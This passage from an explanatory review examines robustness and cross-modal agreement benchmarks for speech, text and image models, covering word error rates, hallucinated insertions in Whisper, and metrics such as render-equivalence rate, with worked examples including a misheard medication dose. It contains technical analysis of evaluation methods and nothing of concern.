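A speech recogniser turns the model's speech back into text, and a sentence encoder compares the result with a reference text. The paper describes the reference both as the original sentence and as the transcript of the clean reading.

The paper also mentions 16 text corruptions at one point, apparently a number carried over from the speech-to-text task. This must be a mistake, because 16 corruptions could give at most 1,600 points and every model scores more than that.

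The choice of reference matters more. These invented cases all start from the sentence "Siobhan caught the early ferry":

| What happens | Transcript of clean reading | Transcript of damaged reading | Errors against the sentence | Errors against the clean transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The recogniser misspells the name both times | Shivon caught the early ferry | Shivon caught the early ferry | 1 | 0 |
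| The recogniser misspells it only the first time | Shivon caught the early ferry | Siobhan caught the early ferry | 0 | 1 |
| The voice drops a word both times | Siobhan caught the ferry | Siobhan caught the ferry | 1 | 0 |

When the clean transcript is the reference, errors that appear in both the clean and corrupted transcripts cancel out. This helps when the recogniser is at fault, but it hides real faults in the voice. Testers should therefore score the model against both the clean transcript and the original sentence. If a model does much worse against the original sentence, someone should listen to its clean readings.

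The published totals are close, ranging from 1,929 out of 2,300 for SeamlessM4T Medium to 2,069 for SpeechT5, a difference of 0.06 in the mean cosine. Moving from light to heavy corruption lowers every model's score by a similar amount, between 88 and 112 points. One would expect this if most of the loss came from the changed wording, which affects all voices equally, rather than from the voices themselves.

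Comparing each damaged sentence with its clean version, using the same encoder and no speech, would give a quick baseline to help test this. If that similarity also averages about 0.90, SpeechT5 has lost almost nothing by reading the sentences aloud. Zhang and colleagues calculated this kind of similarity when they selected their sentences, but they don't include it in their results. Having a person read a few dozen of the damaged sentences into a microphone would give a better baseline but take longer.

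### Look-alike characters

Look-alike characters make a particularly clean test because the corrupted text looks normal and has only one sensible reading. Arigala, Gangwar and colleagues (2026) used them in *Pixel-TTS* to compare two speech models that differ mainly in how they take in text. Both were trained on the same 585 hours of English audiobooks.

The conventional model has a table with one learned embedding for each of 75 characters. A Cyrillic "а" looks like a Latin "a" but isn't in the table, and such a model typically treats an unknown character as a blank. Pixel-TTS draws each character as a greyscale image of 16 by 16 pixels and calculates the embedding from that image, so characters that look alike get similar embeddings.

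The team replaced characters with a probability between 0.1 and 1, using either look-alikes or digits that resemble letters ("th3 w0od"). The table gives the word error rate in percent.

| Text | Conventional model | Pixel-TTS |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | 2.53 | 2.28 |
| Look-alikes, probability 0.1 | 26.67 | 5.00 |
| Look-alikes, probability 1 | 119.55 | 34.88 |
| Digits, probability 0.1 | 15.35 | 9.87 |
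| Digits, probability 1 | 101.15 | 77.18 |

Even the mildest setting raises the conventional model's error rate about tenfold. At the strongest setting the rate passes 100%, which Arigala and colleagues attribute to inserted words. For example, if a garbled reading of "Close the garden gate" is transcribed as "so low sir guard on", all four words are wrong and there is one extra, so the rate is 5/4, or 125%. Silent output would score exactly 100%, because every word would count as a deletion.

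The conventional model still sounded fairly natural while it produced this nonsense. As the model's word error rate rose from 27% to 120%, an automatic rating of its naturalness fell only from 3.97 to 3.21 on a five-point scale. A test of sound quality alone would therefore largely miss the problem.

The results with digits are harder to interpret because the training text contained no digits, so neither model had learned to pronounce "3" as "three". A product that reads out prices and dates has learned this, and it might read "th3" as "th three" even if it worked from images. A simpler defence against look-alikes is to convert them to ordinary letters before they reach the model. Testers should check whether a product already does this, because if it does, they are testing the conversion step and not the voice.

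### MMCBench's speech recognisers

Common Voice volunteers read prepared sentences aloud, so each speech recognition input has a reference transcript. MMCBench uses the output-only score instead of comparing model outputs with these transcripts.

NVIDIA's Conformer and Meta's SeamlessM4T models take the first 14 places, led by Conformer-Transducer XLarge with 1,442 of 1,600 points and SeamlessM4T v2 Large with 1,430. OpenAI's Whisper Large is 15th with 1,388, and S2T Large is last with 1,200. SpeechT5, which has versions for both tasks, is first in text-to-speech but 39th of 40 in speech-to-text, so robustness in one task doesn't reliably predict robustness in the other.

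### Speech Robust Bench

*Speech Robust Bench* (Shah, Solans and colleagues, 2024) tests speech recognisers in 114 scenarios and scores them against correct transcripts. It adds real background noise, room echo and sound effects to clean audiobooks and talks. It also uses accented speech, synthetic voices, and recordings of meetings and dinner parties made with near and distant microphones. A separate part covers deliberate attacks.

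The basic measure is the rise in word error rate compared with clean speech. Before averaging, the team divided each rise by an estimate of how bad the recording sounds, taken from two programs that predict human ratings of sound quality, so added errors count more against a model when the recording still sounds good. The adjusted figures are not percentage points, and lower is better.

| Recogniser | Clean word error rate | Background noise | Room echo | Effects | Distant microphone | Average of all nine categories |
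|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper large-v2 | 8.0% | 3.1 | 4.5 | 2.8 | 40.9 | 13.0 |
| Parakeet RNN-T 1.1B | 5.9% | 4.2 | 11.8 | 6.4 | 48.3 | 15.0 |
| Whisper medium | 7.9% | 2.8 | 5.2 | 3.5 | 41.8 | 15.4 |
| Parakeet CTC 1.1B | 6.0% | 4.2 | 13.5 | 9.6 | 44.6 | 15.9 |
| Canary 1B | 6.0% | 4.4 | 15.3 | 15.0 | 45.7 | 17.5 |

NVIDIA's Canary was then first on the Open ASR Leaderboard, which ranks speech recognisers on public recordings, and Whisper large-v2 was tenth. Here Whisper is first and Canary fifth, mainly because Canary performs poorly on speech with echo or with altered speed or pitch. Whisper is steadier, but it makes more mistakes than Canary on clean speech, so it may not be the better choice for a quiet office.

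The meetings and dinner parties have no clean versions, so Shah and colleagues compare them with audiobooks. The average rise in errors therefore includes the effects of casual speech and people talking over one another. The two categories of such recordings account for about two-thirds of Whisper's total. Without them and the accented speech, the averages are about 5.1 for Whisper large-v2, 6.0 for Parakeet RNN-T and 10.2 for Canary. The three models stay in the same order, but Canary falls further behind.

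Canary's results in Spanish are more erratic. It has the lowest error rate of six models on clean speech, but on accented speech its word error rate rises by 205 percentage points. A rise that large requires the model to insert more words than the speakers said. Canary ranks last for robustness in Spanish, but would rank second if accented speech were excluded.

Larger models were generally more robust, both overall and within the Whisper, Parakeet and Wav2Vec families, but not within the HuBERT family. The amount of training data made little difference.

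### Reverberation

MMCBench's list of corruptions lacks reverberation, which Goswami (2026), in *Whisper-RIR-Mega*, tested on its own. The method uses a room impulse response, a record of how a room echoes a single sharp sound. Combining it mathematically with a clean recording makes the speaker seem to be in that room. Goswami ran five sizes of Whisper on 1,600 audiobook recordings, each with and without the echo. (The paper calls the room responses real in some places and simulated in others.)

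| Whisper model | "Word error rate", clean | With echo | Penalty | Character error rate, clean | With echo | Penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tiny | 54.88 | 70.38 | 15.50 | 3.72 | 7.52 | 3.80 |
| Base | 46.50 | 57.94 | 11.44 | 3.08 | 4.88 | 1.80 |
| Small | 35.88 | 43.31 | 7.44 | 2.05 | 3.04 | 0.99 |
| Medium | 30.06 | 36.00 | 5.94 | 1.90 | 2.38 | 0.48 |
| Large-v3 | 29.00 | 31.31 | 2.31 | 3.07 | 4.51 | 1.44 |

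The penalty falls steadily from 15.50 points to 2.31 as the models get larger. But the first figures can't be ordinary word error rates. A recogniser that gets 29% of words wrong can't get only 3% of characters wrong, and Ginjala and colleagues measured a word error rate of 1.92% for Whisper large-v3 on the same collection of recordings. All ten figures are also whole multiples of 1/1,600. They are probably the share of recordings with at least one mistake, in which case echo raised that share by 15.5 percentage points for the smallest model and 2.3 for the largest.

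By character error rate, the medium model has the smallest penalty, and large-v3 does worse than the small model. One possible explanation is that large-v3 makes few mistakes but some are very long, such as a sentence that nobody spoke. Goswami doesn't examine this, but other tests of Whisper have found such mistakes.

### When recognisers invent words

Many speech recognisers use a decoder that predicts each word from both the sound and the words before it. When the sound is missing, the decoder may continue from the words alone. Ginjala and colleagues examined whether this gets worse when the decoder is a full language model. They tested nine recognisers: Wav2Vec2, which has no language model; three sizes of Whisper, whose decoder learned language from transcripts; and five built on a separately trained language model.

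The clearest results come from about 26,000 recordings in which the team silenced 30% of the sound.

| Recogniser | How much it compresses the sound | Word error rate | Inserted words | Share that are repetition loops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper small | n/a | 57.8% | 51,797 | 86% |
| Whisper large-v3 | n/a | 36.8% | 10,365 | 35% |
| Granite-Speech 8B | High | 38.4% | 10,187 | 49–57% (both Granite models) |
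| Granite-Speech 2B | High | 43.4% | 7,689 | 49–57% (both Granite models) |
| Canary-Qwen 2.5B | Medium | 35.8% | 4,552 | 30% |
| Qwen3-ASR 1.7B | Low | 33.9% | 1,353 | 3% |

Whisper small inserted about two words per recording, mostly by repeating a phrase in a loop. Qwen3-ASR inserted only about one word per 20 recordings, even though it has a full language model, so a stronger language model doesn't necessarily make a speech-to-text system invent more words.

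Ginjala and colleagues think the important factor is how much a model compresses the sound before passing it to the language model. The figures fit this, but the two high-compression models come from one company and the two low-compression models from another, and the companies also used different training data. The team also let Whisper write up to 440 tokens per recording and the newer models only 256, so a Whisper loop could run for longer. That explains some of the 38-fold difference, but far from all of it.

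Adding silence is a fairer test than cutting out speech because it removes nothing the model needs to transcribe, so any extra errors are the model's fault. Inserted silence hardly affected Qwen3-ASR and Canary-Qwen, but Whisper and Granite made more errors as the pauses got longer. For Whisper large-v3, the longest pauses raised the word error rate from 7.7% to 30.4% for speakers from England, but lowered it from 19.2% to 14.5% for speakers with Indian accents. The model had already been inventing words for some of the speakers with Indian accents on clean recordings, and the silence apparently interrupted this.

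Such swings are typical when a few recordings contain very long errors. The 95% confidence interval for Whisper large-v3 on clean Indian-accented speech runs from 9% to 44%. If a test has 100 recordings of ten words each and the model gets stuck in a loop that adds 300 words to one transcript, the overall word error rate rises by 30 percentage points. The mean cosine similarity would fall by only about 0.01, because the worst score a transcript can get is near zero. Since word error rate exaggerates loops and embedding scores almost hide them, testers should count the recordings with loops separately.

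### Models that answer instead of transcribing

Newer speech models often reply to a spoken question without showing a transcript. In *VOCALBENCH-DF*, Liu, Hou and colleagues (2025) tested 22 of them on 2,300 spoken questions, with six kinds of halting or self-corrected speech and three kinds of background sound. A synthetic voice read all the questions. Each model's score is its accuracy on the altered questions divided by its accuracy on the fluent ones, so 1 means no loss. A score can exceed 1 because some wrong answers become right.

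| Change to the question | Average score of the 22 models |
|---|---|
| Background music | 0.97 |
| Pauses | 0.90 |
| Irrelevant talk after the question | 0.90 |
| "Um" and other fillers | 0.89 |
| White noise | 0.88 |
| Other people talking | 0.88 |
| Repeated sounds and words | 0.76 |
| A different question first, then a correction | 0.74 |
| Irrelevant talk first, then a restart | 0.48 |

The overall average is 0.82. A pipeline in which Whisper transcribes the question and GPT-4o answers it scores 0.95. The paper also gives a human score of 0.97, but it is only loosely comparable to the models' scores because the people judged whether they could make out the meaning and didn't answer the questions.

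Repeating whole words has little effect on the score (0.95), but repeating a sound inside a word lowers it to 0.65. This matters for people who stammer, although a synthetic stammer may differ from a real one.

The restart results are suspicious because models either cope almost perfectly or score below 0.3. Liu and colleagues suggest that the weak models fix on the false start and never recover. Another possibility is that the question never reaches them. Whisper's encoder, which many of these models use, takes in 30 seconds of sound at a time, and the irrelevant talk lasts about 28 to 54 seconds, depending on the severity setting. Software that drops everything after the first 30 seconds would often cut off the question. Several of the models that fail here do well when the question comes before the irrelevant talk. Truncation can't explain every failure, though, because Qwen3-Omni has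 a different encoder and also fails. A tester could check whether each model received the question by asking it to repeat the last sentence it heard.

A single condition distorts GPT-4o-audio's average score. The model scores 0.20 with white noise and at least 0.94 in every other condition. Its overall score is 0.89, but it would be 0.97 without the white noise condition. The model may have stopped answering when given white noise rather than misunderstood the audio, but either would lower its accuracy.

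*VCB Bench* (Hu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used real Chinese speech and, where possible, had the same speaker record each sentence again under the new condition. Its results were nearly the opposite of VocalBench-DF's. Echo, fast speech and elderly voices did the most harm, taking one model, GLM-4-Voice, from above 80 points to below 40, while mispronunciations and grammatical errors did little. The two benchmarks don't really contradict each other, because VocalBench-DF has no echo, its noise may be milder, and its restarts are much longer than an ordinary slip of the tongue. Neither benchmark made its different conditions equally strong, so neither can show whether bad sound or halting speech does more harm to models in general.

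### A wrong dose

A transcript can score nearly perfectly on every measure so far and still be dangerous. Suppose a doctor dictates the 12-word sentence "Give Mrs Hale fifteen milligrams of morphine every four hours if needed". The similarities below are invented, but they are typical of how sentence encoders treat small changes.

| Transcript | Word errors | Word error rate | Cosine similarity | Meaning |
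|---|---|---|---|---|
| Give Mrs Hale **fifty** milligrams of morphine every four hours if needed | 1 | 8.3% | 0.97 | Wrong dose |
| Give Mrs **Hall** fifteen milligrams of morphine every four hours if needed | 1 | 8.3% | 0.97 | Wrong patient |
| Give Mrs Hale fifteen milligrams morphine every four hours if **it is** needed | 3 | 25.0% | 0.98 | Correct |

The harmless transcript has three times the word error rate of either dangerous one. Cosine similarity ranks the harmless transcript first, but only by 0.01. In a dictated note of 300 words, the wrong dose would add 0.3 percentage points to the word error rate.

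The mistake is even harder to see in a benchmark total. If 50 of MMCBench's 1,000 recordings contained a dose, and a recogniser got all 50 wrong under one corruption, losing 0.03 on each, its score for that run would fall by 0.15 points out of 1,600.

Real recognisers make errors of this kind even on undamaged recordings. In examples from Ginjala and colleagues, Whisper large-v3 transcribed the surname "Macdonald" as "mc-donnell", and "grow sea monkeys" as "go and see what happens". The second transcript is fluent English, so a reader would have no reason to doubt it.

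Scoring names and numbers separately exposes such errors. Suppose each of 200 recordings has 12 words, including one dose, and a recogniser gets 198 doses right on clean recordings and 184 with background noise. The dose error rate rises from 1% to 8%, but the 14 extra mistakes add only 0.6 percentage points to the word error rate. Counting missing doses and wrong doses separately also helps, because a nurse who sees a gap can ask the doctor but has no warning that a plausible number is wrong.

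New speakers should record these sentences. When Lebryk and colleagues had a generic synthetic voice read the text of public test recordings, many recognisers became less likely to reproduce errors in the official transcripts. How a model handles numbers in a familiar test set may therefore poorly predict how it handles them in a new doctor's voice.

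## Testing whether text, image and speech versions get the same answer

Tests of cross-modal agreement check whether a model gives the same answer when the same content is presented as text, an image or speech. For example, a doctor could type an order for fifteen milligrams of morphine, dictate it, or photograph a printed copy, and a model asked for the dose should report the same one each time.

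### How to match the items

1. Write a question with one correct answer, and prepare it as typed text, as an image of the text and as a recording.
2. In a separate request, ask the model to transcribe the image and the recording.
3. Ask the question in each version, with the same instructions and length limit and with random sampling turned off.
4. Compare the answers question by question.

The transcription step separates misreading from faulty reasoning. If the model transcribes the photographed dose as 50 mg, its wrong answer is a reading error. If it transcribes 15 mg and still gives a different answer from the typed version, the problem probably arises after reading. However, a model may read more carefully when transcription is its only job, so a correct transcription doesn't guarantee that it read the dose correctly when answering.

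Some content can't be matched across text, images and speech. "Blue" and "blew" sound the same, a formula read aloud may leave it unclear where the brackets go, and a photograph contains details that no caption includes. Answers are easiest to compare when they are a letter or a number, because the tester doesn't need a model to score them.

A model can get the same score on the text and image versions of a test while giving different answers to some of the questions. If it gets 80 of 100 questions right in each form, it may have answered as few as 60 correctly in both. Models also sometimes change their answers when only the wording of the instructions changes. Asking the typed question twice, with slightly different instructions, therefore gives a baseline for how much disagreement occurs without the change from text to image.

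### REST

*Same Content, Different Answers* introduced REST (Render-Equivalence Stress Tests), which applies this design to text and images. REST presents every question as typed text, as an image of the whole question in black type on white, and as a mix of the two, for example with the question in the image and the answer options typed.

The questions come from MMLU (exam questions in many subjects), ARC (school science), GSM-Symbolic (arithmetic word problems) and SOEBench, a set of 150 new puzzles. Each puzzle gives equations such as 2A + B = 15 and asks for the value of another expression. The team left out long questions and those with mathematical typesetting, then counted only questions whose letters and digits the model had transcribed perfectly.

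Three measures summarise the answers. The render-equivalence rate (RER) is the share of questions that get the same answer in every format:

$$\text{RER}=\frac{\text{questions with the same answer in all formats}}{\text{all questions}}$$

The cross-modality failure rate (CFR) covers only questions that the model can solve in some format:

$$\text{CFR}=\frac{\text{questions solved in some formats but not all}}{\text{questions solved in at least one format}}$$

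Max modal coverage (MMC) is the score a model would get if someone always picked the best format for it:

$$\text{MMC}=\frac{\text{questions solved in at least one format}}{\text{all questions}}$$

Here are invented answers to five questions:

| Question | Correct answer | Text | Image | Mixed | Same answer? | Formats solved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | B | B | B | B | Yes | 3 |
| 2 | C | C | A | C | No | 2 |
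| 3 | D | D | D | A | No | 2 |
| 4 | A | B | B | B | Yes | 0 |
| 5 | C | A | D | B | No | 0 |

The model gives the same answer to questions 1 and 4 in every format, so the RER is 2/5, or 40%. It solves questions 1, 2 and 3 in at least one format, so the coverage is 3/5, or 60%. It fails two of those three in some format, so the CFR is 2/3, or 67%. Question 4 raises the RER even though the model always answers it wrong, just as repeated errors raise the output-only score.

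The team tested 15 models, including these seven. The last three columns give accuracy on the word problems, and all figures are percentages.

| Model | RER | CFR | Text | Mixed | Image |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 90.7 | 8.7 | 95.1 | 93.7 | 94.1 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 90.3 | 8.9 | 95.6 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| Qwen2.5-VL 32B | 84.7 | 13.6 | 93.6 | 93.1 | 93.0 |
| InternVL3 14B | 78.4 | 19.6 | 91.2 | 91.9 | 93.0 |
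| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 54.3 | 40.3 | 79.4 | 60.1 | 50.5 |
| Phi-4 | 14.9 | 82.3 | 76.5 | 55.8 | 54.5 |
| DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny | 6.6 | 98.0 | 15.5 | 0.8 | 0.7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite scores 29 points lower on the same word problems when they are shown as images, even though it can transcribe them. Phi-4 solves 85.9% of the word problems in at least one format but only 36.7% in all three.

The lowest scores mostly reflect an inability to answer the questions. On MMLU, DeepSeek-VL2 Tiny scores between 25% and 30% in every format, and guessing among four options would give 25%. Three independent guesses all agree only 6.25% of the time, so a low RER is expected. Guessing also inflates coverage. A model that guesses three times has a 58% chance of being right at least once, so high coverage on multiple-choice questions doesn't prove that a model has unused ability. The team avoided this problem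 by illustrating coverage with the word problems, which have no options.

Misreading explains little of the disagreement on REST. Including the questions that models transcribed imperfectly lowers the RER by at most 1.6 points. Asking models to transcribe the image before solving the problem had mixed effects. It raised Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite's accuracy on the word problems by 9.1 points but lowered DeepSeek-VL2 Small's accuracy on MMLU by 13.1 points.

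*Same Content, Different Answers* concludes that models "inherently perform better through the text modality". The results on MMLU and the word problems are consistent with this, as 12 of the 15 models did better with text than with images on each. However, these questions are public, so models may have seen them as text during training. On the new puzzles, which none of the models could have seen, nine did better with text and six with images. Several of these differences are only two-thirds of a point, which is equivalent to one puzzle. Doing better with text is common among these models, but the puzzle results don't show that it is inherent.

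Some of the disagreement may also be ordinary instability in the models' answers. REST didn't run the typed questions a second time with different instructions, so it's unclear how much of GPT-5-mini's 9% disagreement comes from the format. REST also tested GPT-5-mini with minimal reasoning and Claude Haiku 4.5 with its thinking mode off. Longer reasoning might reduce their disagreement, and newer models may do better too. Size alone made little difference. InternVL3 rose from 78.4% at 14 billion parameters to 80.8% at 78 billion, while the 72-billion-parameter Qwen2.5-VL scored a point below the 32-billion one.

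### Fonts, resolution and colour

REST+ tests whether a model's answers change with the look of the text. It renders each of 1,085 MMLU questions as ten images. Nine cover every combination of three fonts and three resolutions, and the tenth uses coloured type. The model also answers each question as typed text, but there is no mixed format.

Agreement is lower than on the MMLU part of REST for 13 of the 15 models. GPT-5-mini's drops from 85.8% to 67.6%. Much of the drop is expected because up to 11 answers now have to match instead of three. If each image had an independent 3% chance of changing the answer, agreement would be 94% with two images and 74% with ten. With only the sharpest images, GPT-5-mini's answers still agree 84.0% of the time.

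Low resolution can reduce agreement by causing models to misread the text, or by changing their answers even when they read it correctly. Claude Haiku 4.5's agreement fell from 76.3% at the highest resolution to 53.6% at the lowest, but it transcribed only 57.4% of the low-resolution images perfectly. Among images it could read, agreement was 76.8% at the highest resolution and 78.5% at the lowest, so the drop came from misreading. GPT-5-mini's agreement fell from 84.0% to 75.1% even on images it had transcribed correctly. Of the 15 models, nine agreed more at the highest resolution and six at the lowest. Counting only correctly read images slightly inflates agreement at low resolution, because fewer images per question pass the reading check and fewer answers have to match.

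The choice of font had no clear effect, even when it was cursive. Thirteen of the 15 models did better with red type than with black, including Qwen2.5-VL 32B, which got 86.8% of the questions right in red and 81.9% in black. But the red questions may have been easier, because the team assigned one colour to each question in rotation. Each colour therefore covers a different sixth of the questions, while the black figures cover them all. Ten models did worse with blue than with black, perhaps because the blue questions were harder. Comparing the red images with black images of the same questions would settle whether red type helps, without running any model again.

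The team also asked yes-or-no questions about chess positions, each presented as a photograph of a board, a diagram and a written description. GPT-5-mini got 61.5% right from photographs, 94.0% from diagrams and 96.4% from text. Its reported RER is 77.5%, which is impossible if it covers the same questions, because the three versions could agree on at most 65% of them. The RER probably covers only positions that the model had read correctly. If so, many of the errors with photographs come from misreading where the pieces are.

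### XModBench adds sound

Unlike REST, *XModBench* includes audio as well as text and vision. It has 10,220 multiple-choice items, each in six versions that use one modality for the question's content and another for the four options, for a total of 61,320 questions. For example, the model may be given the sound of a dog barking and four pictures to choose from, or a picture of a dog and four sounds. The items cover perception, space, time, language and outside knowledge.

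The table shows accuracy in percent for the strongest model, one of the strongest open models and people.

| Content → options | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Qwen2.5-Omni | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision → text | 88.6 | 76.3 | 95.6 |
| Text → vision | 79.8 | 59.6 | 91.8 |
| Audio → text | 71.0 | 62.0 | 92.4 |
| Text → audio | 64.4 | 55.4 | 91.1 |
| Vision → audio | 60.8 | 50.5 | 86.4 |
| Audio → vision | 58.9 | 48.0 | 91.5 |
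| Average | 70.6 | 58.6 | 91.5 |

Modality disparity measures what happens when one modality replaces another and everything else stays the same. To compare text (T) with audio (A), the calculation uses the two pairs of versions that share vision (V):

$$\Delta_{T\text{ vs. }A}=(V{\to}A-V{\to}T)+(A{\to}V-T{\to}V)$$

For Gemini 2.5 Pro, this sum is (60.8 − 88.6) + (58.9 − 79.8), or about −49, so replacing text with audio lowers the score by about 24 points on average. The sum is −33 for replacing vision with audio and about −16 for replacing text with vision. People also find audio a little harder, but their sum for text and audio is only −9.5, so the difficulty of the clips themselves accounts for a small part of Gemini's loss.

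Directional imbalance compares a pairing with its reverse:

$$\Delta_{V\leftrightarrow T}=V{\to}T-T{\to}V$$

Gemini 2.5 Pro scores 8.8 points higher when it sees something and picks a description than when it reads a description and picks a picture. The paper's text describes this difference as a drop in the opposite direction, but its table shows a gain. In one example, the model recognised the sound of a didgeridoo when the options were words but chose the wrong picture when they were images.

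Reversing the pairing also changes the task, because a model with four pictures as options has to examine four images instead of one. VideoLLaMA 2 scored 66.8% when choosing among texts but 26.5%, close to chance, when choosing among images or videos. The model may understand both directions equally well but be unable to handle several clips at once.

*XModBench* sets out to measure agreement, but both of its measures compare average accuracy and don't check whether the model got the same items right in each version. The paper also uses the spread of the six averages as a sign of consistency. PandaGPT is guessing, so it scores about 25% in every version, and its standard deviation of 0.5 makes it nearly perfect by that standard.

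The content is also less closely matched across formats than in REST. A singer's name, portrait and song all identify the same person, but recognising a face and recognising a voice take different knowledge. An album cover may not reveal the genre. A gap between formats on such items can come from what the model has learned about singers or albums, even if it processes sound and images equally well.

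Giving a model sound as well as vision doesn't always help. Gemini 2.5 Pro's score rose from 88.6% with vision alone to 89.8% with both, but Gemini 2.0 Flash's fell from 85.2% to 79.8%. The benchmark doesn't cover Gemini models newer than 2.5 Pro.

### Round trips

If a model can both read and generate images, a tester can have it draw a picture from a caption and then, in a new conversation, answer questions about that picture. If the band caption mentions two women and the model counts two women in its drawing, the item passes.

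A model can pass even when its picture is wrong. If it confuses left and right, it may draw a man on the wrong side and then make the same mistake when describing him, which restores the original caption. Suppose it draws 80 of 100 captions correctly and describes 72 of those pictures correctly. If it also misdescribes 12 of the 20 wrong pictures in a way that restores the caption, it passes 84 items, although both steps worked in only 72.

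A failure is also ambiguous, because the fault could lie in the drawing or the reading. Testers can address both problems by having people or another developer's vision model check the picture separately. They can also replace one half of the loop at a time. If a specialist captioner reads the pictures correctly but the model doesn't, the model's weakness is in reading. The same method works for speech, where the model reads a sentence aloud and then transcribes its own recording.

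### Damaging one, two or three inputs at once

Agreement tests usually use clean inputs, and corruption tests usually damage one input at a time. In *Modality Fault Lines*, Kang, Wu and colleagues (2026) damaged text, vision and audio separately and together. Their test, SCEval, has 273 multiple-choice items from three existing benchmarks, and each item includes text, sound and an image or video. They tested 14 models on these items with 14 kinds of corruption at four strengths, labelled 10, 30, 50 and 70.

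Four of the models were also tested on 29 combinations of corruptions. The table gives their accuracy in percent with missing words and visual noise, both at strength 70.

| Model | Clean | Missing words | Visual noise | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 84.2 | 72.6 | 73.6 | 77.8 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 81.0 | 67.4 | 67.8 | 71.4 |
| Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus | 73.6 | 64.1 | 70.4 | 65.9 |
| MiniCPM-o 4.5 | 74.5 | 63.1 | 65.4 | 65.1 |

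All four models scored 2 to 5 points higher with both noise and missing words than with missing words alone. Kang and colleagues call the combined effect sub-additive, meaning that the joint loss is smaller than the sum of the separate losses. That could happen if both corruptions spoil the same questions, but such overlap can't explain why adding noise raises accuracy. The combined runs may have differed in some other way, such as which words the program deleted, so the exact size of the joint losses is doubtful.

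The paper's headline finding is that, with strong visual noise, all 14 models did worse when the text had mild damage than when it had heavy damage, by 0.5 to 3.6 points. One possible explanation is that models still rely on mildly damaged text but use the picture more once the text is obviously broken. However, the difference is at most about ten questions, and all the models answered the same items, so 14 results in the same direction are weaker evidence than they seem. The paper also states that mild text damage with strong noise was the worst combination for each of the four models. Its table supports this for Gemini 3 Flash and Qwen3.5-Omni-Plus, but the other two did worst with all three inputs damaged.

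SCEval's human checks are more useful to other testers. Annotators first removed damaged pictures and recordings they could no longer interpret. This removed 83% of the images with the heaviest occlusion, so the rest were probably easier. For a sample of conditions, annotators then answered the questions from the damaged inputs before seeing the official answers, and judged whether those answers still held.

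| Most harmful condition | Official answer still held | Models' loss | People's loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text only | 94.7% | 10.7 points | 1.8 points |
| Vision only | 92.4% | 11.0 points | 2.2 points |
| Audio only | 95.1% | 7.0 points | 1.5 points |
| Text and vision | 88.5% | 12.0 points | 3.2 points |
| All three | 84.8% | 15.5 points | 4.6 points |

When all three inputs were damaged, the models lost about 11 points more than people did. Unanswerable questions can't explain this gap, because the losses cover only items whose official answer still held.

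Corrupting the audio does less harm partly because the items depend on it less. Removing the sound lowers Gemini 3.1 Pro's accuracy by 5.7 points, compared with 13.2 for removing the picture and 21.0 for removing the text. Kang and colleagues also report that damaged pictures and sound can be worse than none, but this is hard to confirm, since Gemini 3.1 Pro scores 73.6% even under strong noise, which is higher than its 71.0% with no picture.

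Damage also made the models' mistakes harder to spot. Gemini 3.1 Pro reported high confidence in 11.5% of its wrong answers on clean inputs, and in 28.0% when all three versions were damaged. For MiniCPM-o 4.5, the share rose from 23.4% to 35.2%.

SCEval gives the model all three inputs together and measures accuracy, so it doesn't show whether separate text, image and speech versions would get the same answer. A tester can combine the two designs by running matched items clean and then damaging one version at a time. Suppose the model gives matching answers to the typed and photographed versions of 90 out of 100 questions when both are clean, and 78 when the photographs are blurred. The blur lowers agreement by 12 percentage points. Damaging both versions can raise agreement if the model makes the same guess for each, so the tester should also report how many questions the model answers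 correctly in both versions.

### When the inputs contradict one another

A blurred photograph of the band still supports the caption, so the model should use whatever evidence is still readable. If the photograph is sharp but shows a different band, it contradicts the caption. The model may then have no way to know which input is right, and the best answer may be to point out the conflict.

In *Omni-Modal Dissonance Benchmark*, Al Nazi, Roy Dipta and Parvez (2026) tested contradiction, although they call it corruption. Their benchmark uses 27 objects and events, such as a barking dog or someone playing a guitar, each presented in a video, an audio recording and a short text. They replaced one, two or all three of these inputs with content about something else. The benchmark's 4,080 items cover 255 questions, each with eight combinations of original and replaced inputs, in both real and synthetic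 media. People could identify the object or event from any single input at least 93% of the time, so no input was much less informative than the others.

The questions require both recognition and knowledge, such as how many strings the instrument has. Each has five options, including one to abstain. Across ten models, replacing the text lowered scores by an average of 19.5 percentage points, replacing the video lowered them by 6.1, and replacing the audio had almost no effect.

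When only the text was correct, the models averaged 79.6%. When the video and audio were correct and only the text was wrong, they averaged about 70%. Correct text therefore helped more than correct video and audio combined. When only the video was correct, accuracy was 68.7%, so adding correct audio made almost no difference. When only the audio was correct, accuracy fell to 36.4%. Al Nazi and colleagues note that the text passages may contain richer clues than just the object's name, which could partly explain the text's influence.

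When all three inputs were replaced, human annotators judged that abstaining was right in about 98% of cases. No model abstained in more than about 81% of these cases, and VideoLLaMA2 abstained in fewer than 15%. Asking Gemini 2.0 to reason step by step raised its accuracy on unaltered items from about 90% to 96%, but lowered its rate of correct abstention from 81% to about 51% when all inputs were replaced.

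The results are more debatable when two of the three inputs are replaced. Human annotators abstained in only 1% to 2% of these cases, while Gemini 2.0 abstained in about 44%, which the benchmark counts as too cautious. The annotators' rule was to choose the answer option with the most support among the inputs. If the video shows a guitar, the sound is thunder and the text describes a dog, only the video supports any of the options for a question about strings, so the question and its options make it clear which input to trust. In a real application without those options, it would be sensible for a model to report that the three inputs conflict.

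A further experiment supports this reading. When two Qwen models had to answer without options, their accuracy fell by 25 points on unaltered items and by more than 60 points on items with two replaced inputs, so they had evidently relied heavily on the options.

Corruption can also make the inputs contradict each other. If noise in a recording makes "fifteen" sound like "fifty" while the typed order lists 15 mg, the model receives two clear but incompatible doses. A tester should mark such items in advance and decide what counts as a good response. For a medical order, a good response is to ask which dose is correct.

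### Why the answers differ

One possible cause of inconsistent answers is that a model represents the same thing differently in different formats. The REST team tested this with 1,000 labeled pictures from ImageNet and images of the written labels. For each picture, they found the typed label whose embedding inside the model had the highest cosine similarity, then counted how often that label was correct. Models that matched more pictures correctly also tended to give the same answer across formats more often on REST.

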